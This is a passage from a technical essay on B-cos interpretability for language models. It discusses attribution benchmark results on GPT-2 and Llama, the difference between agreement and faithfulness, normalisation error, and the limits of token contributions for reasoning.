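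The B-cos contributions have the highest average on BLiMP and match the best methods on GPT-2's IOI sentences. Their near-perfect IOI score on Llama is the most striking result, because occlusion scores only 0.4767. But the two methods that came closest to B-cos on GPT-2 have no Llama results, because their developers' code doesn't support that model. Both scored 1.0 on GPT-2's IOI sentences, so they might have done as well as B-cos on Llama.

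On GPT-2, B-cos leads ALTI-Logit on BLiMP by only 0.017, and that lead depends on which grammar tests are included. ALTI-Logit did better on five of the nine types. For pairs like "herself" and "themselves", it scored 0.976 to B-cos's 0.753. The B-cos lead comes mainly from two tests of whether a noun agrees with the word before it, as in "this sketch". On the simpler of these, B-cos scored 0.931 and ALTI-Logit 0.646, but occlusion was close behind B-cos at 0.903.

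B-cos performed worst on sentences like "Even Suzanne has really joked around", where the foil is "ever". Its MRR on GPT-2 was 0.457, below the 0.612 of a random ranking. The converted model's average probability gap on these sentences was only 0.0002, so there was almost no preference to explain.

The comparison also leaves out a useful control, W(x)x computed on the original GPT-2 and Llama. In the toxicity tests on conventional BERT, this map matched or slightly beat the best post-hoc methods. The generators are under much less pressure than the classifiers to align their weights with their inputs, because B is only 1.1, the output layer is linear and the loss doesn't require large logits. Much of their agreement with the expected evidence may therefore come from holding the attention weights and normalisation divisors constant, which doesn't require conversion.

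### Why agreement is not faithfulness

MRR measures whether an explanation points to the word a linguist would expect to matter, which may not be the word that affected the model's prediction. If a model gave "herself" a higher probability because of an accidental pattern in its training text, a faithful explanation would not rank "Katherine" first, so it would score worse. As in the grid pointing game, an explanation could also score well without using the model, here by always highlighting the first name in the sentence.

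The IOI task shows the difference more clearly. In the mango example, the second "Kristi" identifies the giver. If it were replaced with "Juana", the natural answer would be "Kristi". A model that solves the task therefore has to use this word, but the MRR counts only the first "Juana" as evidence. The second "Kristi" might affect the answer by directing attention to "Juana". Its B-cos contribution would not include this influence on the attention weights, so an explanation could omit it and still score 1.0. Occlusion can detect the influence but would score lower if it ranked "Kristi" above "Juana".

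Normalisation also makes contributions differ from effects. B-cos contributions treat its divisors as constants, a simplification many researchers also make when they study ordinary language models. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error for the attention heads in GPT-2 small. They estimated each head's direct effect on the correct logit with the final divisor held constant, then removed the head's output and recalculated the divisor. The two results differed by 49% of the average effect. The difference disappeared when they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation.

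The 49% applies to the heads of an ordinary GPT-2, so the error for the tokens of a B-cos model may differ. But B-cos GPT-2 keeps its normalisation layers and treats their divisors in the same way. Removing normalisation might be a remedy, since in the experiment it raised GPT-2 small's loss by only 0.07 compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

A masking test, like the comprehensiveness test for the classifiers, would measure more directly whether the generators depend on the highlighted tokens, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. Such a test is harder to design for generators because GPT-2 and Llama, unlike BERT, did not learn during pretraining to handle a special token in place of a missing word. For occlusion, they chose a padding token over a vector of zeros, which would be unlike anything in normal input and could have an effect that varies with position.

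*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the lack of a trained representation for missing information as a reason to abandon next-token prediction. Its model uses text diffusion, so it is trained on text that includes positions with no information and can fill in tokens in any order. It also passes every prediction through a layer of explicit concepts, which lets a user steer the output. B-cos contributions describe how the network weighted the tokens it received, so computing them doesn't require a representation of a missing token, although checking them by removing tokens does.

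### Reasoning and recalled facts

Token contributions are often less informative for multi-step reasoning and tasks that need outside knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations based on concepts or written in ordinary language may be more useful in these cases.

Suppose a model completes "The author of Hamlet was born in" with "Stratford". The contributions might highlight "Hamlet" and "born", which would show which words prompted the answer. They wouldn't show whether the model first identified Shakespeare and then retrieved his birthplace, or had learned to associate the play directly with the town. They also wouldn't show whether the answer is true or where the model learned it. The explanation divides the score only among the words of the prompt, but the model's knowledge is stored in its weights.

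Wang and colleagues report contributions only for tokens. Splitting the score among hidden neurons, as Böhle and colleagues did for images, might reveal an intermediate step such as "Shakespeare", but someone would first have to find out what the neurons represent.

If the model writes its reasoning before answering, the intermediate step is in the text and can receive a contribution. The contributions to the final word may then come mainly from the sentence before it. To find out why the model wrote that sentence, a reader would need to explain its tokens too, and so on back to the original question.

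### The largest model so far

Llama-3.2-1B, with a little over 1 billion parameters, appears to be the largest language model converted to B-cos form. No published text generator seems to have been pretrained with B-cos layers from the start. Work on B-cos networks in 2026 has instead dealt with graphs (Groß and colleagues) and with improving the conversion of vision transformers (ALOE).

Two models are too few to show how the performance lost in conversion changes with model size. Llama lost more than GPT-2, but it is also a newer design with gated layers and had far more pretraining to preserve. Further B-cos pretraining recovered part of the accuracy that BERT lost on film reviews, so longer training might also help a generator. Testing the effects of size and longer training would require converting models of several sizes and giving the original models the same extra training.
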